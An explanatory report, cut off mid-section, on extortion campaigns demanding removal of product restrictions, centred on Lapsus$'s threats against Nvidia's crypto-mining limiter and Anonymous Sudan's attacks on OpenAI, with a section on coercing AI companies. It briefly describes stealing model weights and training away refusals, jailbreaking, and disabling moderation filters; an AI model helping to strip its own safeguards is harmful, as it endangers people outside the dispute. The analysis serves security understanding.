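# Extortion That Demands the Removal of Product Safety Restrictions

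## What these demands are and how they differ from a ransom

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ told the chipmaker Nvidia to remove a feature that slowed its graphics cards when they mined cryptocurrency, and threatened to publish stolen company files if it refused. The attempt failed, and the group then offered to sell its own bypass for $1 million, according to a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

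Most criminals who extort companies ask for money. A few demand, instead of money or in addition to it, that the company remove a safety restriction, which is a limit built into a product or set as a rule for its use to prevent harmful or unwanted uses. Extortion is a demand backed by a threat of harm that the person making the threat has no right to inflict. Legal definitions are narrower and differ by country. Leverage is whatever lets the attacker hurt the company, and a concession is whatever the company gives in response, whether a bank transfer or a new version of its software.

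Stolen data is the usual leverage. In data extortion, the attacker copies a company's files and threatens to publish them, sometimes locking the company's systems as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims* reports that 65% of the extortion claims handled by the insurer Resilience in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half. An attacker can also mount a denial-of-service attack, which floods an online service with traffic so that users cannot reach it. Some attackers also target people. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes a gang called Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters that combines data theft with denial-of-service attacks, floods of email, threats of violence against executives' families, and "swatting", which means reporting a fake bomb or hostage-taking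 so that armed police go to the victim's door.

This leverage doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. Lapsus$ claimed to hold a terabyte of Nvidia's files, and it could have used the same files to demand cash. Most of what security teams know about keeping intruders out therefore applies here unchanged, and the differences begin only when the demand arrives.

### What the company gives and what it gets

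When a company pays criminals to keep stolen data private, they say that they have deleted their copy, but the company has no way to check. Resilience's report describes this as "a payment for a promise from a criminal". A company that buys a decryption key, by contrast, quickly finds out whether the key works.

The ransomware group LockBit broke that promise on a large scale. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reported that when police from several countries seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid. The British agency's later statement, *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, said that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. Many advisers had told victims the opposite. They expected LockBit to keep its word because its income depended on it,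 according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims. Coveware also describes a theft of customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of them.

Paying may help a little. Resilience estimates that 30–40% of stolen data eventually leaks after payment and 40–50% after refusal. That gap of about ten points comes from one insurer's claims, and the companies that paid may have differed from those that refused. Victims seem to doubt that paying is worthwhile, since Coveware found that only 15% paid in data-theft-only cases in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low.

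Now compare what Lapsus$ asked for. In the message that the security company Sophos reproduced, the group wanted Nvidia to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that removed the limit. Anyone with one of those cards could have installed the update, started mining and measured the speed. The attackers would have known almost at once whether Nvidia had complied, and so would Nvidia's customers, its competitors and any other extortionist who was wondering whether the company gives in. (Criminals can also check that a payment has arrived, of course. But a ransom can stay private, and a change to a product on sale around the world cannot.)

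If Nvidia had complied, it would have received only a promise from Lapsus$ to "forget about" the stolen folder, which is no easier to verify than deletion. A victim who agrees to change a product therefore gets as little in return as one who pays a ransom.

This kind of demand also requires the company to keep complying. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) warns that some victims pay a ransom more than once, because criminals keep the data and come back months later. Still, each payment is complete when it arrives, and the criminal can spend it whatever the victim does next. A change made in a software update can be reversed in the next one. Nvidia could have restored the limiter a month later, and Lapsus$ would have needed a new threat, or an old one that still had force, to stop it. ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers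 make additional demands* quotes a further demand from the group, that Nvidia make its drivers open source "from now on and forever", a condition that a demand for cash would not need.

How easily a company can reverse a change depends on where the restriction sits. A company can switch a filter on its own servers back on in minutes. Restoring a restriction in the firmware of a customer's card is harder, because the owner of an unlocked card can decline the next update. Once a company has published source code, it cannot make that code secret again. Many product changes can be reversed, but an attacker with some foresight would demand one that is difficult or impossible to undo.

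The last difference is who is affected. A ransom takes money from the company that pays it and finances more crime, which does real but diffuse harm to others. A product change affects everyone who uses the product and some people who do not. If Nvidia had complied, miners would have gained and gamers would have faced more competition for scarce cards. This also gives the attacker a public to appeal to, which an ordinary ransom gang lacks. The Lapsus$ message began, "We decided to help mining and gaming community". The Board found that researchers disagreed about what drove the group. Lapsus$ claimed to care only about profit, but notoriety, amusement and ideology were also plausible motives.

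### Three kinds of restriction

Nvidia's limiter was a commercial restriction, and a safety restriction only in a loose sense. When the driver software detected that a card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, it halved the card's speed. Nvidia wanted to leave its scarce gaming cards to gamers, and it sold a separate line of processors to miners. Sophos explains that the limiter had nothing to do with overheating or damage. Removing it would have annoyed gamers and upset Nvidia's plans, but it is hard to see how it would have physically harmed anyone.

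Conduct and content rules govern what people may do or publish with a product, such as bans on sexual images or on harassing other players in a game. Reasonable people disagree about where to draw these lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that AI models, for example, cannot match everyone's preferences equally. Part of the public may therefore agree with an attacker's demand for a different rule, if not with the method.

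Some safety restrictions guard against serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. If a company dropped such a safeguard under threat, it would endanger people who had no part in the dispute. Even if the company restored it a week later, users would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

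A single chatbot can have a cap on messages for free users, a rule against erotica and a refusal to help with pathogens. An extortionist could demand that the company remove any of these restrictions, and it would be a mistake to treat the three demands as equally serious just because the same company received them.

The methods of intrusion used against Nvidia carry over almost entirely to an AI company, and so does the unreliability of a promise to delete stolen data. Nvidia's decision is a much weaker guide to what an AI company would do. A commercial limit protects the company's own business, so the company has good reason to resist removing it. A safeguard mostly protects outsiders, and a firm that looked only at its own accounts might find dropping one cheaper than paying a ransom. Lawsuits, regulators and the embarrassment of having let criminals edit its safety rules would all be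 reasons to refuse. No one can predict the outcome with much confidence, because there is no public record of an AI company facing the choice.

### Stealing a model and removing its safeguards

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* describes them as the internal values that determine what the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

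Safeguards are the safety restrictions on a model. Some are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Others surround the model: filters on what users type and what the model answers, the company's instructions to the model, account checks and usage rules. Bengio and colleagues treat the two groups as successive lines of defence.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves behind the surrounding safeguards on the company's servers. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can try to train them away, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to make models that robustly resist this kind of tampering. After the theft, the attacker needs nothing more from the company, and the company cannot get the copy back. The company's own service continues unchanged for everyone else.

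When a company is forced to remove safeguards, it keeps the model's weights but has to make the change itself, by switching off a filter or releasing a retrained model. Depending on the demand, every user of the service may then get the version with weaker safeguards. But the company still controls the system and can restore the safeguards later.

Defences against theft only partly protect against coercion. The Rand Corporation, a US research institute, has a five-level framework for how well AI companies protect their weights. Mehta, citing the Financial Times in December 2026, reports that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level. A company could reach the fifth level and still be vulnerable to coercion if an engineer whose family is being threatened can disable a filter alone. A thief could also combine the two attacks by threatening to publish stolen weights unless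 the company relaxes its safeguards.

Jailbreaking is easier than either of these routes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI security policy, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though still open to some attacks. If Rescorla is right, a skilled attacker has little reason to extort a company for what a jailbreak can provide. Forced removal would then matter most for people without that skill, who could reliably get what they cannot get now.

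### Pressure that is not extortion

People often push companies to loosen restrictions, and most of that pressure is lawful. When Nvidia announced its limiter in 2021, some readers of Sophos's blog complained that it was unfair to people who both played games and mined, and one asked whether it broke antitrust law. Lapsus$ attacked the same limiter a year later, but its threat set it apart from those readers. A customer may threaten to buy from a competitor, join a boycott, or sue, because any customer is allowed to do those things.

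Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often give its maker a deadline and publish the details once it passes. This resembles an ultimatum, but the researchers have not stolen anything, and they want the company to protect its users better.

Government orders to lift a restriction also differ from extortion because they rest on legal authority and a company can contest them in court. However, officials sometimes make threats whose legality is disputed.

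### How much evidence there is

The evidence on extortion that demands a change of product or policy comes from a handful of cases. Nvidia's is the best documented, but even the record on Lapsus$, the group that attacked it, is incomplete. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group a ransom, while other experts told the Board that some victims had paid. Some organisations the group had attacked declined to take part in the inquiry.

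For AI companies there is less still. As of early December 2026 there is no known public case in which criminals forced an AI company to drop safeguards against dangerous use, or tried to by extortion. Several recent incidents come near it, and each lacks something:

- In 2025 a group called LunaLock attacked a platform for commissioned artwork. Dataconomy's *LunaLock ransomware hits Artists Clients with AI training threat* (2025) reports that AI training was part of the threat, but the demand was for money, starting at $50,000.
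- Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a 2026 theft of private AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk. The group responsible, FulcrumSec, opened by asking for $25 million.
- James (2025), in *‘Agentic AI Has Been Weaponized’*, covers criminals who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to run extortion schemes, down to calculating the ransoms. Claude was the tool, and the victims were other organisations.
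- CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* concerns a break-in at OpenAI, reported in September 2026. The intruders were security researchers from a small firm in India, and no extortion followed.

The lack of a public case is limited evidence that no such extortion has occurred. The Board complained that companies chronically underreport attacks and threats, and an AI company that gave in would have an extra reason to keep quiet. It could present a looser filter as an ordinary product update. Users would notice that the model had become more permissive but would have no way of knowing why.

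## How hackers tried to make Nvidia remove its crypto-mining limiter

Until 2022, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned new coins by running the same calculation on one input after another until they found a result the network would accept. Their earnings depended largely on their hash rate, the number of inputs they could try per second. Graphics cards suit this work because they do many small calculations at once. According to Sophos, they mine five to ten times as fast as an ordinary processor for the same electricity.

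Miners bought graphics cards in bulk. So did resellers hoping to profit from the shortage, and gamers who wanted a single card often had to pay well above the list price. In February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale, Nvidia announced the limiter, which halved the card's hash rate for Ethereum. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on the company's blog, that the limiter would be part of the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. Games would still run at full speed. Nvidia's separate processors for miners had no display outputs, so mining businesses could pack them closely together and nobody could play games on them.

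The limiter had worked for less than a month when Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that the company had given developers and Windows testers the driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiting code. Two hardware sites installed it and found that their cards mined at full speed. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

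Withdrawing the driver achieved little. An RTX 3060 accepts only drivers that carry Nvidia's cryptographic signature, and this one's signature had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it. Smith told a reader that Nvidia had "made a mistake that they can never undo". The driver kept some checks, including one for the narrow data connection typical of mining rigs, and it ran only on Windows, while industrial miners prefer Linux. Even so, Smith estimated that an unlocked card could earn about $5 a day.

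Six weeks later Nvidia restored the limit, but only on cards it had not yet shipped. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that cards shipping from mid-May would not work with drivers older than a new release, including the faulty one. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown one or two tiny fuses in the chip to enforce this. Owners of earlier cards could stay on the old driver and keep mining. The mistake suggests what would have happened if Nvidia had given in to Lapsus$ a year later, when the group demanded a signed update for the whole 30 series.

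In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Those models had originally gone on sale without it, so Nvidia had the new ones labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The change did not affect cards that people already owned.

Some of Sophos's readers welcomed the limiter, and some accused gamers who complained that they also mined of making it up. One commenter under Smith's article complained that Nvidia was protecting its own future sales. When mining stops being profitable, miners sell their used cards to gamers, and those cards compete with new ones. A mining processor with no display output can't compete with new gaming cards in this way. Nvidia didn't give this as a reason, but the incentive is real, and it helps explain why an attacker could present the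 limiter's removal as a favour to ordinary customers.

### The break-in and the first demands

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, based mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil. Several people involved in its attacks were minors. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group did much of its business in public, on a Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers. There it announced break-ins, advertised for insiders at target companies and held polls on whom to attack next.

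Nvidia said it became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. The hackers claimed that by then they had been inside for about a week and had gained administrator rights on many systems. IT Pro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack* cites press reports of outages in the company's email and developer tools, and MSSP Alert's *Nvidia cyberattack timeline and recovery updates* (2022) mentions a report that parts of the business were offline for two days.

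On 26 February Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and accused Nvidia of hacking it back and encrypting the stolen files. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Data Leak Exposed Proprietary Information but Wasn’t a Russian Ransomware Attack* (2022), the hackers said they had to enrol their machine in Nvidia's device-management system to use its private staff network, and they believed Nvidia had reached them through that system. Nvidia said only that it had no evidence of ransomware on its own systems, which neither confirms nor denies the accusation. Lapsus$ said it had a backup, so the counter-attack, if there was one, did not remove the threat.

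The group seems to have asked for money first. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on 3 March, says the group initially demanded a payment and later demanded product changes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Data-breach* (2022) also describes the first demand as a ransom, which Nvidia "possibly didn't meet". Neither article gives a sum, and CPO Magazine calls the amount unspecified.

Then, on 28 February, Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from every 30-series card, writing that "otherwise we will leak hw [hardware] folder". Sophos took the folder to be the whole terabyte of data the group claimed to have stolen, but Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs* reports that Lapsus$ later described it as a 250-gigabyte part of that data.

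The group said the folder held design files in Verilog, a language for describing a chip's circuits, and details of the security processor in Nvidia's cards. SemiAnalysis explains that a rival with complete files could study the designs and perhaps rebuild them for another factory. It called this a potential national security disaster because Chinese firms could use the designs to catch up. It also noted that the files might be encrypted, which would make them of little use.

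In the message, the hackers supported their demand with one factual claim: that the limiter slowed games as well as mining. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* said the site had not seen this claim anywhere else. If the claim had been true, many more of Nvidia's customers would have had a reason to side with the hackers.

### A second product demand within a day or so

On 1 March, with the limiter still in place, Lapsus$ made a much larger demand, telling Nvidia to "COMPLETELY OPEN-SOURCE" its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux. That would mean publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. If Nvidia did not agree by Friday 4 March, the group threatened to release the chip files for all its recent graphics processors, including the RTX 3090 Ti, which was not yet on sale.

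The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022) reported that people on Reddit generally condemned the hackers, but that many said open drivers would at least make Nvidia's cards work better on Linux. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* reported that some users in the hackers' Telegram chat cheered, while others mocked the demand as unrealistic.

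Brett Callow, a threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told The Daily Swig that he couldn't think of another case with "such odd, non-cash demands". He guessed that the hackers were gamers and miners themselves and, after failing to get cash from Nvidia, hoped at least to get faster cards.

Lapsus$ had promised to forget about the hardware folder if Nvidia removed the limiter, but about a day later it was using the same chip designs to demand something else. A company considering giving in would have had to conclude that removing the limiter would not be enough, and that the group might keep making demands whatever the company conceded.

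Lapsus$ also weakened its demand by offering, in the 28 February announcement that made it, to sell a tool that bypassed the limiter. As Sophos pointed out, nobody would buy such a tool if Nvidia removed the limit for everyone. Sophos suggested that the offer might have been meant as extra pressure, since there is less reason to defend a restriction that miners can already evade. But the offer also gave Nvidia a reason to do nothing, because the company would gain little by removing the limiter if a bypass was about to go on sale anyway.

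In a public statement to several outlets at the beginning of March, Nvidia did not mention any of these demands or say that it was refusing them. The company said that it had strengthened its network, hired outside specialists and notified the police, and that it expected no disruption to its business. It confirmed that the intruder had taken staff credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak them, but it never confirmed the figure of one terabyte. People usually describe the outcome as a refusal because the limiter stayed, the drivers stayed closed and the Board recorded the extortion as a failure. It is unknown whether anyone at Nvidia exchanged messages with the group in private.

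### The leak

Lapsus$ published what it called "part one" of the data at the end of February, before its deadline and around the time it first demanded the limiter's removal. HotHardware and CPO Magazine both put this release at 20 gigabytes. The Board, writing more than a year later, gives a total of about 150 gigabytes. Later releases might explain the difference, or the smaller figure might be the size of a compressed file, but the published accounts don't settle it. By either figure, Lapsus$ did not publish most of the terabyte it claimed to have.

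The files that did leak were valuable. According to SemiAnalysis, they included the source code of Nvidia's drivers (among them those for data-centre and AI processors), the code of DLSS, its technique for sharpening game images with AI, and the configuration of two unreleased chip generations. HotHardware was soon able to publish a chart of specifications for the next range of gaming cards. SemiAnalysis expected established Western competitors to avoid the stolen code for legal reasons but feared that others would use it.

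The leak also exposed 71,335 employee accounts, according to the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned, quoted in The FPS Review's *Over 70,000 NVIDIA Employee Email Addresses and Password Hashes Leaked* (2022). The files held hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, and hackers soon worked out and circulated many of the originals. Nvidia had listed only 18,100 employees in late 2020, so PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* inferred that the data included former employees. The company made all its staff choose new passwords, which protects its own systems but not former employees who used the same password elsewhere.

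The leak also harmed people with no connection to Nvidia. The files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which developers use to prove that a program is theirs and that nobody has altered it. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported within days that criminals were putting Nvidia's signature on malicious software. Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that Windows still accepts expired certificates on drivers, which have deep access to a computer. Nvidia's refusal therefore harmed outsiders, although Lapsus$ had released these particular files before its deadline, and agreeing on 4 March would not have undone the release.

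Nothing happened when the deadline passed on Friday. On Saturday the group asked its followers to "GIVE US TIME" and threatened to block anyone who asked about Nvidia. It had meanwhile published about 190 gigabytes of data from Samsung. Browning, a journalist at the South African news site IOL, noted afterwards that both Nvidia and Lapsus$ had gone silent about the deadline. None of these reports describes a release of the hardware folder. The group may never have had readable chip designs, or it may have found a buyer or lost interest. These explanations have different implications for the next company that receives such a threat, and there is no good way to choose between them.

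### The bypass and the price of a promise

Before the deadline for its demands to Nvidia had passed, Lapsus$ also tried to sell a way around the limiter. SemiAnalysis says that the group used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limit, offered it for $10 and then raised the price to $1 million. According to the Board, the group also wanted an unspecified share of the buyer's proceeds. The Board says the offer came after the extortion had failed, but Digital Trends reported the $1 million price the day before the deadline.

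Lapsus$ aimed the offer at companies that write mining software. The tool supposedly worked without any change to the card's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. Lapsus$ told potential buyers that this meant "big money for any miner developer". It had told its followers that it would not release a finished bypass for free, in case the bypass damaged their cards. But according to ITPro, it also said that "any developer with a good brain" could build one from the files it had already leaked, even though it was asking a million dollars for its own.

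Buyers had another reason to hesitate, because Ethereum's developers were preparing to replace mining with proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up coins they already own confirm transactions. After that, nobody could mine Ethereum on any card, limited or not. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to turn every Nvidia GPU into a Bitcoin mining machine* warned that miners would have little time to earn back their investment, and Digital Trends thought the tool made no sense at that price. The Board could not find out whether anyone bought it.

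### Why Lapsus$ did it

The Board's inquiry is the most careful public account of Lapsus$, but it has limited detail on this case. Nvidia appears only in its footnotes. The Board also chose not to determine which attacks were carried out by Lapsus$ and which by similar gangs, so its list of extortion attempts covers all of these groups.

The demand about the mining limiter stands out in that list because nearly all the others are about money, and many are half-hearted. Someone texted one telecommunications company to demand $4 million. Another company was asked for a "small reward/fee" in exchange for deleting its data. Executives at a technology firm ignored the emails they received and faced no further consequences. One victim received several demands with different amounts and deadlines. The Board says Lapsus$ demanded payments "while rarely following up", which fits the silence after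 4 March well.

The Board did not choose between the possible motives, and it could not tell whether they were those of one group or of different members using the same name. Researchers told the Board that humiliating a famous company raised the group's standing among other criminals, so a demand could be worthwhile even if it was bound to fail. Some attacks looked political, including one on Brazil's health ministry that may have reflected opposition to the country's Covid policies. Krebs on Security concluded from the gang's leaked chats that its teenage leader cared little about ransoms and was obsessed with stealing and publishing source code. If so, the demand for open drivers was closer to what the leader wanted than the demand for money.

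The FBI had found no evidence of ransom payments and was not aware of the group selling stolen data. The FBI did not rule out that victims had paid without telling the police. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that Nvidia paid.

### How the limiter ended

The limiter stayed in place for about seven months after the threat, but miners had beaten it well before then. Sims recalled in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that they had been looking for ways around it since the first cards shipped. For a long time they had only partial success. Some of the supposed unlocking tools were malware, including one that HotHardware says was circulating the week before Lapsus$ made its demand. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. The leaked source code may have helped someone bypass the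 limiter, but there is no public proof of it.

In September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which ended Ethereum mining. The following month Nvidia released driver 522.25, which no longer enforced the limit.

Nvidia had now done what Lapsus$ had asked, but it is very unlikely that the company was giving in to the demand. The limiter existed to put miners off buying gaming cards, and by October Ethereum could no longer be mined, so Nvidia lost almost nothing by removing it and miners gained very little. Lapsus$ was also no longer able to carry out a threat, since the last message that the Board knew of on its public channel dates from 30 March. If Nvidia had been giving in, it would have removed the limiter in or soon after March, when the change was still worth money to miners and the group could still punish a refusal. Nvidia kept the limiter throughout that period.

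Whether Nvidia gave in to the demand about its drivers is slightly harder to judge. In May 2022, ten weeks after the demand, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system. Lapsus$ had wanted complete drivers for three operating systems. Nvidia released only this part, for Linux alone, and kept the large body of software above it closed.

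Ten weeks is also a short time to prepare and legally clear so much code. The open modules rely on firmware that moves much of the driver's work onto a small processor on the card, and Nvidia had been shipping that firmware with its Linux drivers since 2021. This suggests the technical groundwork was older than the break-in, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia had already decided to publish the code. The leak could have influenced the timing, because a company loses less by publishing source code that thieves have already put online. An internal plan or schedule from before February 2022 would settle the question. Without one, the most likely explanation is that the project was already under way, and there is no positive evidence that Nvidia was giving in to the hackers.

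### The trial, and how far one case goes

In August 2023, a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old member of the group, had committed the acts alleged against him, and convicted a 17-year-old member who cannot be named for legal reasons. The charges included blackmail, and the Nvidia attack was part of the case. Psychiatrists had judged Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so the jury did not rule on his criminal intent. Police had arrested both teenagers in January 2022 over an earlier hack and released them under investigation, only weeks before the Nvidia break-in. In December 2023, the judge sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave the younger defendant an 18-month youth rehabilitation order.

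The hackers' age and circumstances affect what others can learn from the outcome. Lapsus$ was skilled at breaking into companies but bargained badly. It asked for money, then for the removal of the limiter, then for the drivers. It leaked data before its own deadline and did nothing visible when the deadline passed. Nvidia's experience is therefore little guide to dealing with an attacker who makes a single demand, holds the stolen files until the deadline and then publishes them.

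The restriction was also unusual because it would soon be obsolete. In March 2022, everyone who followed Ethereum knew that mining was due to end, though the date kept slipping. The limiter had perhaps a year of use left, while the hackers were threatening designs that had cost Nvidia billions. Based on that comparison alone, Nvidia should have given in, but it didn't. One plausible reason is that it couldn't trust the hackers' promise in return, as their open-source demand had just shown. Nvidia may also have expected other hackers to make demands if it gave in, or it may not have taken the group seriously. The company has never publicly explained its decision, so these reasons are guesses.

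The case shows that criminals will use stolen data to demand a change to a product, and that a large company can leave such a demand unmet, lose source code and staff passwords, and keep operating. Lapsus$ never carried out its main threat, to release readable chip designs, so nobody outside Nvidia can estimate how much more the company would have lost if it had.

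## Other campaigns that demanded a change of product or policy

At least two earlier cases resembled Nvidia's, although Brett Callow said in 2022 that he couldn't think of another like it. In 2014 hackers told Sony Pictures to withdraw a film, and in 2015 another group told the owner of the dating site Ashley Madison to shut the site down. Since then attackers have made similar demands of OpenAI, Reddit, Google and the publisher of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Of the known campaigns, the attacks on OpenAI came closest to coercion over how an AI model behaves.

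### Anonymous Sudan and ChatGPT

A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan began attacking websites in January 2023. According to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024), it launched more than 35,000 denial-of-service attacks in about a year, against hospitals, government offices and large companies. It boasted about them on Telegram, in channels that at times had 80,000 subscribers, and often linked to an outside service showing that the target was offline.

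The group rented servers from hosting companies. These servers sent requests through thousands of other people's misconfigured machines, which hid the source of the traffic (Krebs on Security, 2024). Many of the requests went to the target's application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the service.

Such attacks gave the group much less leverage than a stolen file would have, because the group had nothing to publish and could pressure a company only while the attack was working.

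ChatGPT had partial outages for about two and a half hours on 7 November 2023 and a major one the next morning, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. More problems followed around noon, California time. That evening, OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" (a denial-of-service attack from many machines at once) on its status page, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023). The company declared the incident over the following afternoon.

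Anonymous Sudan used Telegram to claim the attack on OpenAI and list its reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) quotes the group's odd demand that day, a message telling OpenAI that "we will force you to admit it's a DDoS attack". The group said it had already done the same to Microsoft. OpenAI's notice did admit it in a sense, though it named no attacker. But a company explaining an outage to its customers would probably have written the same sentence without any threat.

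By mid-December the group had new demands. After an outage of around 40 minutes, it wrote that it would keep attacking until OpenAI fired Tal Broda, its head of research platform, and ChatGPT "stops having dehumanizing views of Palestinians". Broda had posted in support of Israel during its war with Hamas. In October 2023, he replied to a picture of bombed buildings in Gaza by urging the Israeli army to show "no mercy". Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about the group's claims.

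The group repeated the demand two months later. Croft (2024), in *OpenAI hit by Anonymous Sudan DDoS for executive's political comments*, reports another attack on 14 February 2024 and a longer list of grievances. The group objected to meetings between OpenAI's chief executive and Israeli officials, to the use of AI in weapons and to OpenAI being an American company. It also said that the model had a "huge bias" that OpenAI had to fix. The group threatened to continue its attacks unless OpenAI resolved these issues, "especially firing Tal Broda".

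As evidence of bias, Anonymous Sudan published ChatGPT's answers to whether Israelis deserve justice and whether Palestinians do. Both answers said that everyone generally deserves justice, but the one about Palestinians added that the matter was complex and highly debated. A user could reasonably complain about that difference. However, the group never said which questions ChatGPT had to answer differently or what would count as a good answer. A chatbot can also word its reply differently each time someone asks, so the group could always have found another answer to cite as evidence of bias. Lapsus$, by contrast, could have tested whether Nvidia had complied by measuring a graphics card's speed.

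The demand concerned what the model said about a political subject, so it belongs with disputes over content rules. The attackers did not ask OpenAI to remove any safeguard against dangerous use, and if anything they wanted the model to be more careful about one group of people. The case shows that attackers have tried to dictate a model's behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that they would try to make a model help with weapons.

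The group's screenshots in Croft's article included ChatGPT error messages reading "Error in Moderation". OpenAI's moderation system checks messages for prohibited content. The error suggests that the attack disrupted this check and that ChatGPT withheld its answer when the check failed. This is the safer design, because if a service answers anyway, an attacker can disable its filter without breaking into the company's systems.

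OpenAI never publicly discussed the demands, and it announced neither a dismissal nor a change to the model in response. Broda deleted the posts and apologised, saying that they had "understandably caused discomfort and hurt". Other people had also been circulating the posts, so he had reasons to apologise that were unrelated to the outages. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT's answers changed. OpenAI has retrained and replaced its models many times since, and it may well have wanted to remove that difference between the two answers for its own reasons.

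Arrests ended the campaign. Krebs on Security reports that the authorities detained two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed and Alaa Omer, in March 2024, and that the US government seized the group's servers. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the investigation, saw no activity from the group afterwards. The indictment, which a US court unsealed in October 2024, charges both brothers with conspiracy to damage computers. Alaa, the elder, could get up to five years in prison. Ahmed faces three further counts and a possible life sentence, because prosecutors allege that he meant some of his attacks to kill. They cite attacks on apps that warn Israelis of incoming rockets and an attack on a Los Angeles hospital, which had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

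At that time the government would not say where it was holding the brothers, and they had not been extradited. Neither appears to have stood trial in the United States since, so the charges remain allegations. The indictment's passages on OpenAI quote the November message about admitting the attack but not the December demands, so they confirm the attacks but add nothing about the attempt to change the model. Prosecutors also list a January 2024 attack on the API of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but quote no demand connected with it.

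#### What the group was after

CrowdStrike considers the indictment strong evidence that no government ran Anonymous Sudan, and concludes that the brothers mainly wanted notoriety. Many observers had first thought the group was a front for Russia, and Paganini (2023) called it pro-Russian in *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services*.

The FBI had a more commercial explanation. Krebs on Security quotes its view that the famous attacks were in effect advertisements for a service that the group rented out at $150 a day. Knocking ChatGPT offline would have been good publicity for it. The group also asked some victims for money. In June 2023 it told Microsoft that it would stop its attacks for $1 million, and a day after it attacked Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site, it offered to "negotiate a price".

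Still, the group's political motives were probably at least partly sincere. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* says prosecutors described the scheme as ideologically motivated extortion. The group repeatedly attacked Israeli targets and presented its attack on the hospital as revenge for the bombing of hospitals in Gaza. None of its published messages to OpenAI asked for money. The brothers most likely did dislike OpenAI's ties to Israel but chose their specific demands as they went along. In November they wanted an admission, and by December they had focused on an executive whose posts were already notorious.

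### BlackCat and Reddit's prices

In February 2023, someone tricked a Reddit employee into entering a password on a copy of the company's internal login page. The employee soon reported the mistake, but the intruder had already copied internal documents, source code and contracts. BlackCat, a ransomware gang also known as ALPHV, later said it had stolen 80 gigabytes of compressed data in the attack.

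The gang wrote to Reddit in April and again in June but got no answer. On 17 June it publicly demanded $4.5 million and the withdrawal of Reddit's new API charges. TheWrap's *Web Criminals Blackmail Reddit, Demand Reversal to Controversial Site Changes* reports that the gang originally wanted only the money and added the second demand later.

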